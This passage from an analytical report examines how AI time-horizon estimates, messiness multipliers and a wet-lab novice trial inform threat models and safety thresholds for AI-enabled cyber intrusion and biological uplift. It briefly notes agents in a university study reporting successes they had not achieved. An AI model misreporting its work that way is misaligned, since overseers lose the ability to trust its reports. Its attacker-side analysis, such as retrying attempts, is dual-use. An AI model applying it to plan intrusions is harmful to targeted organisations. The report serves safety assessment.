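The trial gives rare evidence of how long novices take to do real laboratory work. After up to 156 hours, 94% hadn't finished the core tasks. METR's method counts only successful attempts, so it would have used the nine people who finished and given an estimate of no more than 156 hours, however long the other 144 would have needed. If the same 6% of the remaining novices had finished in each further eight-week block, it would have taken about 11 blocks, or roughly 1,800 hours, for half of the novices to finish. People learn, so the real figure is probably lower, although some might never have succeeded. Leaving failures out of human times changed METR's time horizons by less than half, but for novices in a laboratory it could shorten the estimate by a factor of ten.

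Experts predicted these results badly. Hong and colleagues had planned on 18.8% of the internet group completing the core tasks, and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12.0%, but only 6.6% did. For the AI group, the survey predicted 27.0%, five times the actual rate. People had also expected cell culture to be hard, because researchers traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. The specialists therefore overestimated success on the core tasks, underestimated it on cell culture, and misjudged which step depended most on tacit knowledge. Analysts ask for the same kind of guess when they ask an expert how long a step in a threat model would take a novice.

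The trial's work was shorter than the real thing because participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, the tasks were separate, and Active Site had simplified some of them, especially the DNA assembly. But a determined person could spend longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings, or get help from somebody with experience, all of which the trial's rules forbade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that its forecasters thought a fivefold gain from AI in a future trial would come with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently believed that much of what keeps a novice from causing an outbreak lies outside the tasks in the trial.

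### Bad advice or clumsy hands

SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's records to check the natural explanation for its result, that the novices had good instructions but lacked the skill to follow them. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and a colleague examined the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice of materials and method that a person can make entirely at a computer.

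The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so the laboratory work looked like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several possible materials, with the right ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to find out what they had actually used in their last attempt:

| What happened to the 77 people in the AI group | Number |
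|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Made the right choices but didn't succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, only 17 had made the right choices. Among everyone who chose correctly, 12 of 29 succeeded (41%), about twice the rate the original coding implied. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper estimate, since nobody knows how the others would have done with the right materials. The others were probably weaker on average, because people who choose correctly are likely to be more careful at the bench too.

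The models had often given wrong advice about the choice. A perfect user might not have got the same wrong advice, because novices also wrote vague questions, which the models of 2025 handled badly. Hong and colleagues found that, in this task, the AI group sent its first request for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

The reanalysis weakens the trial as evidence for the tacit-knowledge argument. Nearly half of the people who failed had used the wrong materials or method, and a specialist could have written out the right choice in a few lines. The trial still gives the argument some support, because more than half of those who chose correctly failed at the bench or ran out of time, with written instructions available throughout.

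### Why test scores did not become finished experiments

The reanalysis explains part of the gap between o3's success on the written test and the novices' failure in the laboratory. The rest probably comes from how the test presents its problems and from what laboratory work requires of a person.

In a written troubleshooting question, an expert has already noticed that something is wrong, selected the relevant facts and put them in technical language. A novice looking at a dish of cells may not know that anything is wrong. Hong and colleagues make the related point that experts can spot a poor answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't do either. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which suggests that the problem was how they used the models and the answers they got, rather than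 how much they used them.

Some of the missing knowledge was visual and physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. This supports Revill and Jefferson's view that technology can pass on some tacit knowledge, but it is some evidence against the claim that text from a model can replace that knowledge. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

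Laboratory work also involves delays that a test leaves out, because the effects of mishandling cells take days to appear. If diagnosing a failure takes a novice an hour and repeating the experiment takes a week, a model that diagnoses instantly saves an hour. If the novice would otherwise have guessed wrong four times, the model saves a month. The troubleshooting test can't show which of these is more common, because it has no experiments to repeat, so it gives an analyst almost no information about how much time a model would save. A high score is a reason to think that a model can do the consulting part of a laboratory step, but the analyst still has to estimate the hands-on work and the waiting separately.

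A time horizon counts working hours, but much of a biological procedure is waiting. If an analyst enters a week-long procedure with two hours of handling as 168 hours, it will look far beyond what an agent can do. Entering only the two hours leaves out the delay before anyone learns whether the procedure worked.

### Stronger models

Repeating the trial with current models would help in estimating today's risk, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, which they expect could find larger gains. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, and that they handle poor questions better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists two other laboratory trials. The one with eight participants found no evidence that AI helped, and the one with 10 leaned in favour of AI but was too small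 to support a conclusion.

Written tests are less and less able to fill the gap. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in the existing biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models, though a set of hard ones still does. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw results, on the grounds that older tests use tidy charts and images that scientists picked for publication, while everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and blurry pictures.

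*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, tested something closer to expert judgement. It took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, gave agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked them to choose the next experiment. Biologists checked every task, and each answer was marked against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. ARTEMIS had the same weakness on the university network, where it could exploit flaws once somebody told it roughly where to look.

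The laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one, so a score of 41% may be too low. But choosing the next experiment is similar to the skills in the lower rows of Jia and colleagues' table, which take people months or years to learn. If the newest models are still weak at this but are now reliable on the choices that many of the novices got wrong, they should shorten the early part of a novice's learning much more than the later part.

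The records from the DNA assembly task allow a rough estimate of what better advice alone would have achieved. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the highest rate that Rodriguez and colleagues allow, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Two thirds of the AI group would still not have completed it after eight weeks.

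## Whether to correct human-time estimates, and by how much

Real operations are messier than benchmark tasks, but the evidence doesn't support multiplying every human-time equivalent in a threat model by any particular factor, such as three. Published data give factors from just over one to more than 100, depending on assumptions that nobody can settle yet. Several errors in the comparison also make agents look weaker than they are, so a multiplier could make a good estimate worse. Analysts would do better to estimate the missing work directly, in hours, and keep a margin for error.

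### Which way each error points

The analyst's estimate of the human hours a step takes can be wrong, as can the evaluator's estimate of an agent's horizon. The formula compares the two, so an error in either can make the danger look greater or smaller than it is.

| Source of error | Effect on the numbers | Estimated danger |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst times a clean version of the step, without scoping, dead ends, concealment or coordination | Too few hours for the step | Too high |
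| The agent's horizon comes from tasks tidier than the step | Horizon too long for that work | Too high |
| A program passes work that the attacker could not use | Horizon too long | Too high |
| The analyst records a specialist's hours, but the horizon is in newcomers' hours | Too few hours for the step | Too high |
| The analyst times a different newcomer on each step | Too many hours, because each newcomer learns the surroundings again | Too low |
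| METR's human times leave out failed attempts | Benchmark tasks look too short, so the horizon is too short | Too low |
| Evaluators test single, unaided attempts | Success rate too low for an attacker who can retry or help the agent | Too low |

Scoping means deciding what needs doing at all, and benchmark instructions do it for the worker.

Low-context baseliners' hours are the right ones to compare with an agent's horizon, but they may be too long for estimating how much labour the agent would save a practised criminal group. In METR's repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and such a group might be faster than a baseliner by a similar ratio. A threat model may therefore need two time estimates for the same step.

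#### Retries and helpers

Retrying can make up for part of a messiness penalty. If messiness cuts an agent's chance of success from 50% to 26%, three independent attempts would give it a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts at the same task are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of runs in which one AI attempted the same task repeatedly. If the runs in a set were independent, METR's formula implies that about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, for example, three attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 26% to only 41%. Ten attempts would raise it to 56%, compared with 95% if they were independent.

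Retries are cheap. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a Google engineer would earn for the same work. But retries help an attacker only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded and the failures don't harm the attack. Those conditions are more likely to hold when the attacker is decrypting a stolen file than when they are logging in to a monitored server.

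A person who supplies context and corrects mistakes also reduces the penalty, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did. The threat model should include that person's time, because someone without access to an expert can't run an operation that needs one.

#### People fail as well

The time-horizon method holds agents to a fixed success rate, although people often fail at the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues paid human baseliners to spend up to eight hours on a task, but calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for them. They think this is artificially low, because the pay encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to another task.

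*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the baseliners' results to define a different horizon, the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the baseliners were. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. It is useful for judging whether an agent could replace a hired human, but less useful for predicting whether an operation would succeed, since an agent can beat an unreliable person and still fail most of the time. Any effect of the pay scheme on the baseliners' success rates would also affect this horizon.

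### Turning messiness scores into a multiplier

The most direct basis for a multiplier is the regression in which each extra messiness factor was associated with a success rate 8.1 points lower than task length predicts. Kwa and colleagues didn't convert that slope into hours, but their formula can be used to do so.

The conversion requires a value for β. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, then β × ln 5 = ln 4, which gives β ≈ 0.86. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 0.87 in the same units.

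If an agent completes a task half the time, adding three messiness factors lowers its success rate by 24.3 percentage points, to about 26%. The formula gives the same rate for a clean task 3.4 times as long as the agent's horizon, so adding three factors is equivalent to multiplying the hours by 3.4. If the 8.1% per factor is instead a proportion of the predicted rate, a reading the paper also allows, success falls only to 38% and the multiplier is 1.8.

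| Extra messiness factors | Success if each costs 8.1 points | Multiplier on hours | Success if each costs 8.1% of the predicted rate | Multiplier on hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 1.5 | 46% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 34% | 2.2 | 42% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 26% | 3.4 | 38% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 18% | 6 | 34% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10% | 14 | 30% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1% | 140 | 26% | 3.4 |

The bottom row matters most for real operations. The average task in METR's suite scores 3.2, and breaking into a defended company network would score at least nine, or about six more. The percentage-point reading would make a four-hour step in that intrusion as hard for an agent as 560 hours of clean work, while the proportional reading would make it as hard as 14 hours. The 140-fold penalty implied by the first reading is not credible, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on AISI's hardened range are hard to reconcile with a penalty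 anywhere near that size.

Even the figure of 3.4 is fragile:

- It changes with the starting point. If the agent's chance on the clean task is 30% and not 50%, the same three factors multiply the hours by almost 10.
- The slope has a wide margin of error. Counting the 46 task families as the sample, the published correlation implies a true slope of roughly 4 to 12 points for each factor. Three factors would then mean a multiplier of between 1.7 and 9.
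- It depends on β. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. If they were, they would be about 50 times shorter than the 50% horizons, β would be 0.35, and three factors would mean a multiplier of 20.

The multiplier of 20 is the least likely of these. Nguyen and Fithian also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and for the strongest AIs the resulting success curves nearly matched those from a simple formula like METR's.

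All of these numbers also depend on the regression's slope, which is probably too steep to begin with.

### What two reanalyses do to the multiplier

A multiplier also assumes that tripling a task's length makes it harder by the same amount whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated how hard each task was for AIs from the pattern of successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

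The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most.

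If an analyst multiplies a five-minute step by 3.4 to get 17 minutes, METR's formula predicts that the chance of success for an AI with a ten-minute horizon will fall from 64% to 39%. But tasks of five and 17 minutes are about equally hard for AIs, so the real chance should hardly change.

For current models, which have horizons of many hours, the problem is with long tasks. METR's data stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. Multiplying a 12-hour step by 3.4 corrects it to 41 hours, which is outside the range where there is evidence for the formula.

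They did this without considering messiness, assuming for the sake of argument that METR's tasks represent real work and that human times mean the same thing on every task. The flat stretch is therefore a problem even for clean software tasks. They also plotted the AIs' estimated abilities without converting them into hours, and the result was almost identical to METR's published horizons after rescaling. A horizon can therefore be a good way to rank models and follow their progress even where its hours are misleading.

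ErnestScribbler's reanalysis bears more directly on the size of a multiplier. An analyst who applied the proportional version of the three-factor multiplier, 1.8, would be correcting by less than the 2.3-fold error that systematically wrong human times could introduce.

Counting failed human attempts also reduces the multiplier, because it raises agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. If the analyst's hours for an operation already allow for failure, a multiplier of 3.4 falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and one of 1.8 falls to between 1.2 and 1.4.

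METR has made this sort of correction where it had the data. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people succeeded 72% of the time, so METR divided their times by 0.72, which raised its time estimates by 38%. That correction used a success rate measured on the same tasks, whereas a messiness multiplier for an intrusion is not based on any such measurement.

ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias that the public data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and both the estimated level and growth of time horizons could be wrong.

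### Adding hours instead of multiplying them

A multiplier corrects for missing context worse than for any other part of messiness. Contractors lost about 80 minutes on each repair in METR's repository, which made a five-minute job take 17 times as long but would add only 7% to a 20-hour job. A large company takes longer to learn than one repository, so the added time should grow with the size of the surroundings, but not in proportion to the length of each step.

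The analyst can treat other omissions in the same way. Suppose a clean version of a step takes a newcomer 10 hours, and the analyst adds 4 hours for finding the right system, 5 for dead ends and 5 for staying unnoticed, for a total of 24. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the longest METR has measured for a public model, the formula gives a 70% chance of success at 10 hours and 53% at 24.

Agents might still do worse on the messy version than on 24 hours of clean work, because the regression compares tasks of equal length. Multiplying the 24 hours by 3.4 as well would lower the chance to 28%. But part of the slope probably arises because the human times for messy tasks were too short, so applying both corrections in full would count some of the missing hours twice. The best estimate is probably between 28% and 53%.

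The added hours are also guesses, and specialists in Active Site's laboratory trial guessed badly. But someone who has done the work can judge whether five hours is enough for dead ends and explain why, while nobody can check a general factor of three that way.

Extra hours also don't help when the necessary information is out of reach. Soon after METR's first paper, Epoch AI asked why AI systems had not taken over email, since most messages take a person less than an hour. Many email replies depend on what the writer wants, what is on their calendar or what they said in an earlier conversation. An agent without access to those facts would fail at a reply that takes a person two minutes. An intruder who can't find out which engineer approves changes at a power company has the same problem. Getting that information belongs in the threat model as a separate condition that the attacker must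 meet, with its own probability.

The same essay argues that an AI able to do every one-second task would not necessarily be able to do every job. Any job can be split into one-second pieces, but splitting it creates a need for context that links them. When analysts split an operation into very short steps, each step looks easy, and their total leaves out the work of carrying information from one step to the next.

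### The one-month argument

An agent that can work for long enough might learn its surroundings by itself. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as the horizon to forecast partly because an AI that reached it might pick up context as a new employee does, and then do high-context as well as low-context work.

If that is right, any penalty for missing context should shrink as horizons grow, and a multiplier estimated on an agent with a one-hour horizon would be far too large for one with a 100-hour horizon. The penalty could also shrink quickly. A one-month horizon is about 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it in the autumn of 2027, whereas the original forecast centred on 2029.

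The argument is weaker for an attacker than for an employee. A new employee has an account, a manager and colleagues who want the newcomer to succeed. An intruder's agent has to get its context from people who would stop it if they noticed. It might still learn a great deal from stolen emails and internal manuals, which it would read much faster than a person, but someone may detect it during a month of reading. In a laboratory, some of what a newcomer learns in the first month is manual skill.

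METR's tasks don't test the argument either, because their designers chose ones that need little context. An agent could reach a one-month horizon by completing large, precisely specified programs, as agents have done on MirrorCode, without having to work out how an organisation operates. Kwa and colleagues note that onboarding can take from a few weeks to more than a year, so one month is only a rough marker. A better test would give an agent several weeks of access to a company's records, then measure whether its success on that company's jobs rises to the level the clean tasks predict.

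### How safety thresholds use human time

Few thresholds require converting hours to capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body that leading AI developers set up, reports that companies' safety frameworks most often use capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. It calls capabilities an indirect proxy for risk. Outcome-based thresholds start from threat scenarios and concern whether a model could uniquely enable one. An assessor could use human hours as evidence for either type without writing a number of hours into the threshold.

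Time does appear in thresholds for biology, but there it means the time a person saves, which is the difference between how long the work takes with and without the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), developers broadly agree that a model becomes critical when its help meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled people need to create a biological threat.

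Leaving out messy work can exaggerate the share of time a model saves. Suppose a model cuts the tidy part of a project from 10 hours to two, an 80% saving. If the project also contains 30 hours of messy work that the model doesn't help with, the total falls from 40 hours to 32, a 20% saving. If the model helps with the messy part too, the saving could be larger than the tidy tasks suggest. Multiplying the times with and without the model by the same factor wouldn't correct the estimate, because the share saved would stay the same. Learning the true saving requires timing people on the whole project, or breaking it into parts and asking which ones the model speeds up.

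*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes halting development when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. This threshold would replace OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, which the paper criticises as too permissive, hard to measure and easy to escape.

The proposal has the advantage that outsiders could check it. Two months is about 334 working hours, and at the current rate models would go from 27 hours to 334 in about 13 months. A 2.3-fold error in the human times would move that date by a little over four months in either direction. Raising the threshold by 3.4 times to allow for messiness would delay the halt by about six months. METR also could not measure when models cross the threshold without many tasks several hundred hours long. Still, self-improvement consists largely of software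 research, which resembles METR's tasks more closely than an intrusion or a laboratory project does, so a rule in hours is easier to defend for self-improvement than for most other dangers.

### A margin, a multiplier or a direct test

An assessor who has to act on these numbers can allow for their errors by keeping a fixed safety margin, setting a separate multiplier for each domain, or testing agents on messy versions of the work.

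#### A fixed safety margin

A messiness multiplier makes a step look harder, so a company adds safeguards later. A safety margin has the opposite effect, because it leads the company to add them earlier in case the estimate is wrong.

The margin can at least be based on measured quantities. If human times may be off by a factor of 2.3 and horizons double between rounds of tests, a margin of 4.6 covers both. For a 100-hour step, the assessor would act once an agent's horizon reached 22 hours, and METR has already measured a longer horizon than that. If all the numbers were exact, an agent with a 22-hour horizon would have about a 21% chance of completing the step on one attempt, which is worth worrying about if the harm is severe enough.

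Multiplying the same step's time estimate by 3.4 first would raise the trigger to 74 hours and delay action by about six months. If the multiplier were right, the delay would spare legitimate users some unnecessary restrictions. If it were wrong, the model would be available without safeguards while it could already do the step. For severe harms, missing safeguards are far worse than unnecessary restrictions, so an uncertain multiplier should not use up most of the margin.

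The success rate that the attacker needs can matter more than either adjustment. At β = 0.86, an attacker who accepts a 20% chance of success can use the agent on tasks five times longer than its 50% horizon. Epoch AI estimated that requiring a 99% success rate would shorten the horizon by a factor of roughly 100. The same agent could therefore handle much longer tasks for a group attacking hundreds of companies, which can tolerate many failures, than for one trying to sabotage a single power station.

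Horizons at high success rates are also the least reliable. METR noted in January that its formula has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon. An assessor who needs a 95% or 99% figure should measure reliability on the step itself.

The weakness of a margin is that it assumes the horizon was measured in a relevant domain. No reasonable margin makes a horizon measured on software tasks informative about growing cells, and applying one there would mostly produce false alarms or false reassurance at random.

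#### A multiplier for each domain

Separate multipliers would avoid treating hacking and laboratory work alike. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real tasks in the same domain, but it doesn't know how big the gap is or whether it's a constant ratio rather than a difference in the rate of progress.

Software has the most data, and its ratio of benchmark to in-house horizons ranged from about 5 to 110 depending on the assumptions. METR's experiment with scrambled folders would even give a correction in the other direction, since people slowed down and the agent improved. To do better, researchers would need to time people and run agents on clean and messy versions of many tasks in each domain.

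A good multiplier would also go out of date. If OpenAI's in-house 50% horizon kept doubling every five months and METR's every 3.6 months, the ratio between them would double in about 13 months. The ratio between horizons in different domains can change much faster. In METR's comparison, horizons on a maths contest doubled about every three months and those for Tesla's self-driving system about every 20 months. At those rates, the ratio between them would grow more than tenfold in a year.

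In some domains, human time is the wrong scale for task difficulty. METR doesn't calculate horizons where doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by a factor of less than about 1.28 for most models. At that limit, multiplying the hours by 3.4 would lower a 50% chance of success only to 39%. Video questions fall below the limit because a model's chance of answering correctly barely depends on the video's length. Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues found human time to be a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A threat model for work where human time predicts success poorly needs another measure of difficulty.

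#### Direct tests on messy tasks

A direct test avoids the conversion. AISI can't say how many human hours its Zero Energy range represents, but it still found that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the network. The university study likewise found that agents reported successes they hadn't had, which no multiplier on hours would have revealed.

These tests take a lot of work to build and soon become outdated. Zero Energy took five months to build and no longer separates the strongest models. Work that people must grade is even slower. Ranges and laboratory exercises also show what today's models can do but give little basis for forecasting, which a time horizon with a known doubling time provides.

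Human hours are therefore most useful for deciding when to run a direct test. METR has written a template safety framework for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. It separates general-capability and pre-hazard thresholds from hazardous-capability thresholds and includes an early-warning protocol. A horizon with a wide margin suits the early thresholds because crossing it only leads to a closer look, so it can be wrong by a factor of several without much harm.

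The assessor can also use the multiplier to check whether messiness matters to the decision, by comparing the agent with the step's estimated hours and then with 3.4 times as many. If the agent looks incapable in both cases, a direct test can probably wait, and if it looks capable in both, the company should add safeguards without waiting for a test. For a 24-hour step and an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the agent's chances of success are 53% and 28%. Both are too high to dismiss when the harm is severe, so further argument about the multiplier would not change what the company should do.

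Some steps, such as growing a dangerous virus, are too risky to test directly with novices. The nearest alternative is a trial with harmless substitutes, like Active Site's. These trials take months, so the models they test are usually out of date by the time the results appear. The assessor therefore has to add a margin to the results for how much models have improved since the trial, and that margin has to be large because time horizons are doubling every few months.
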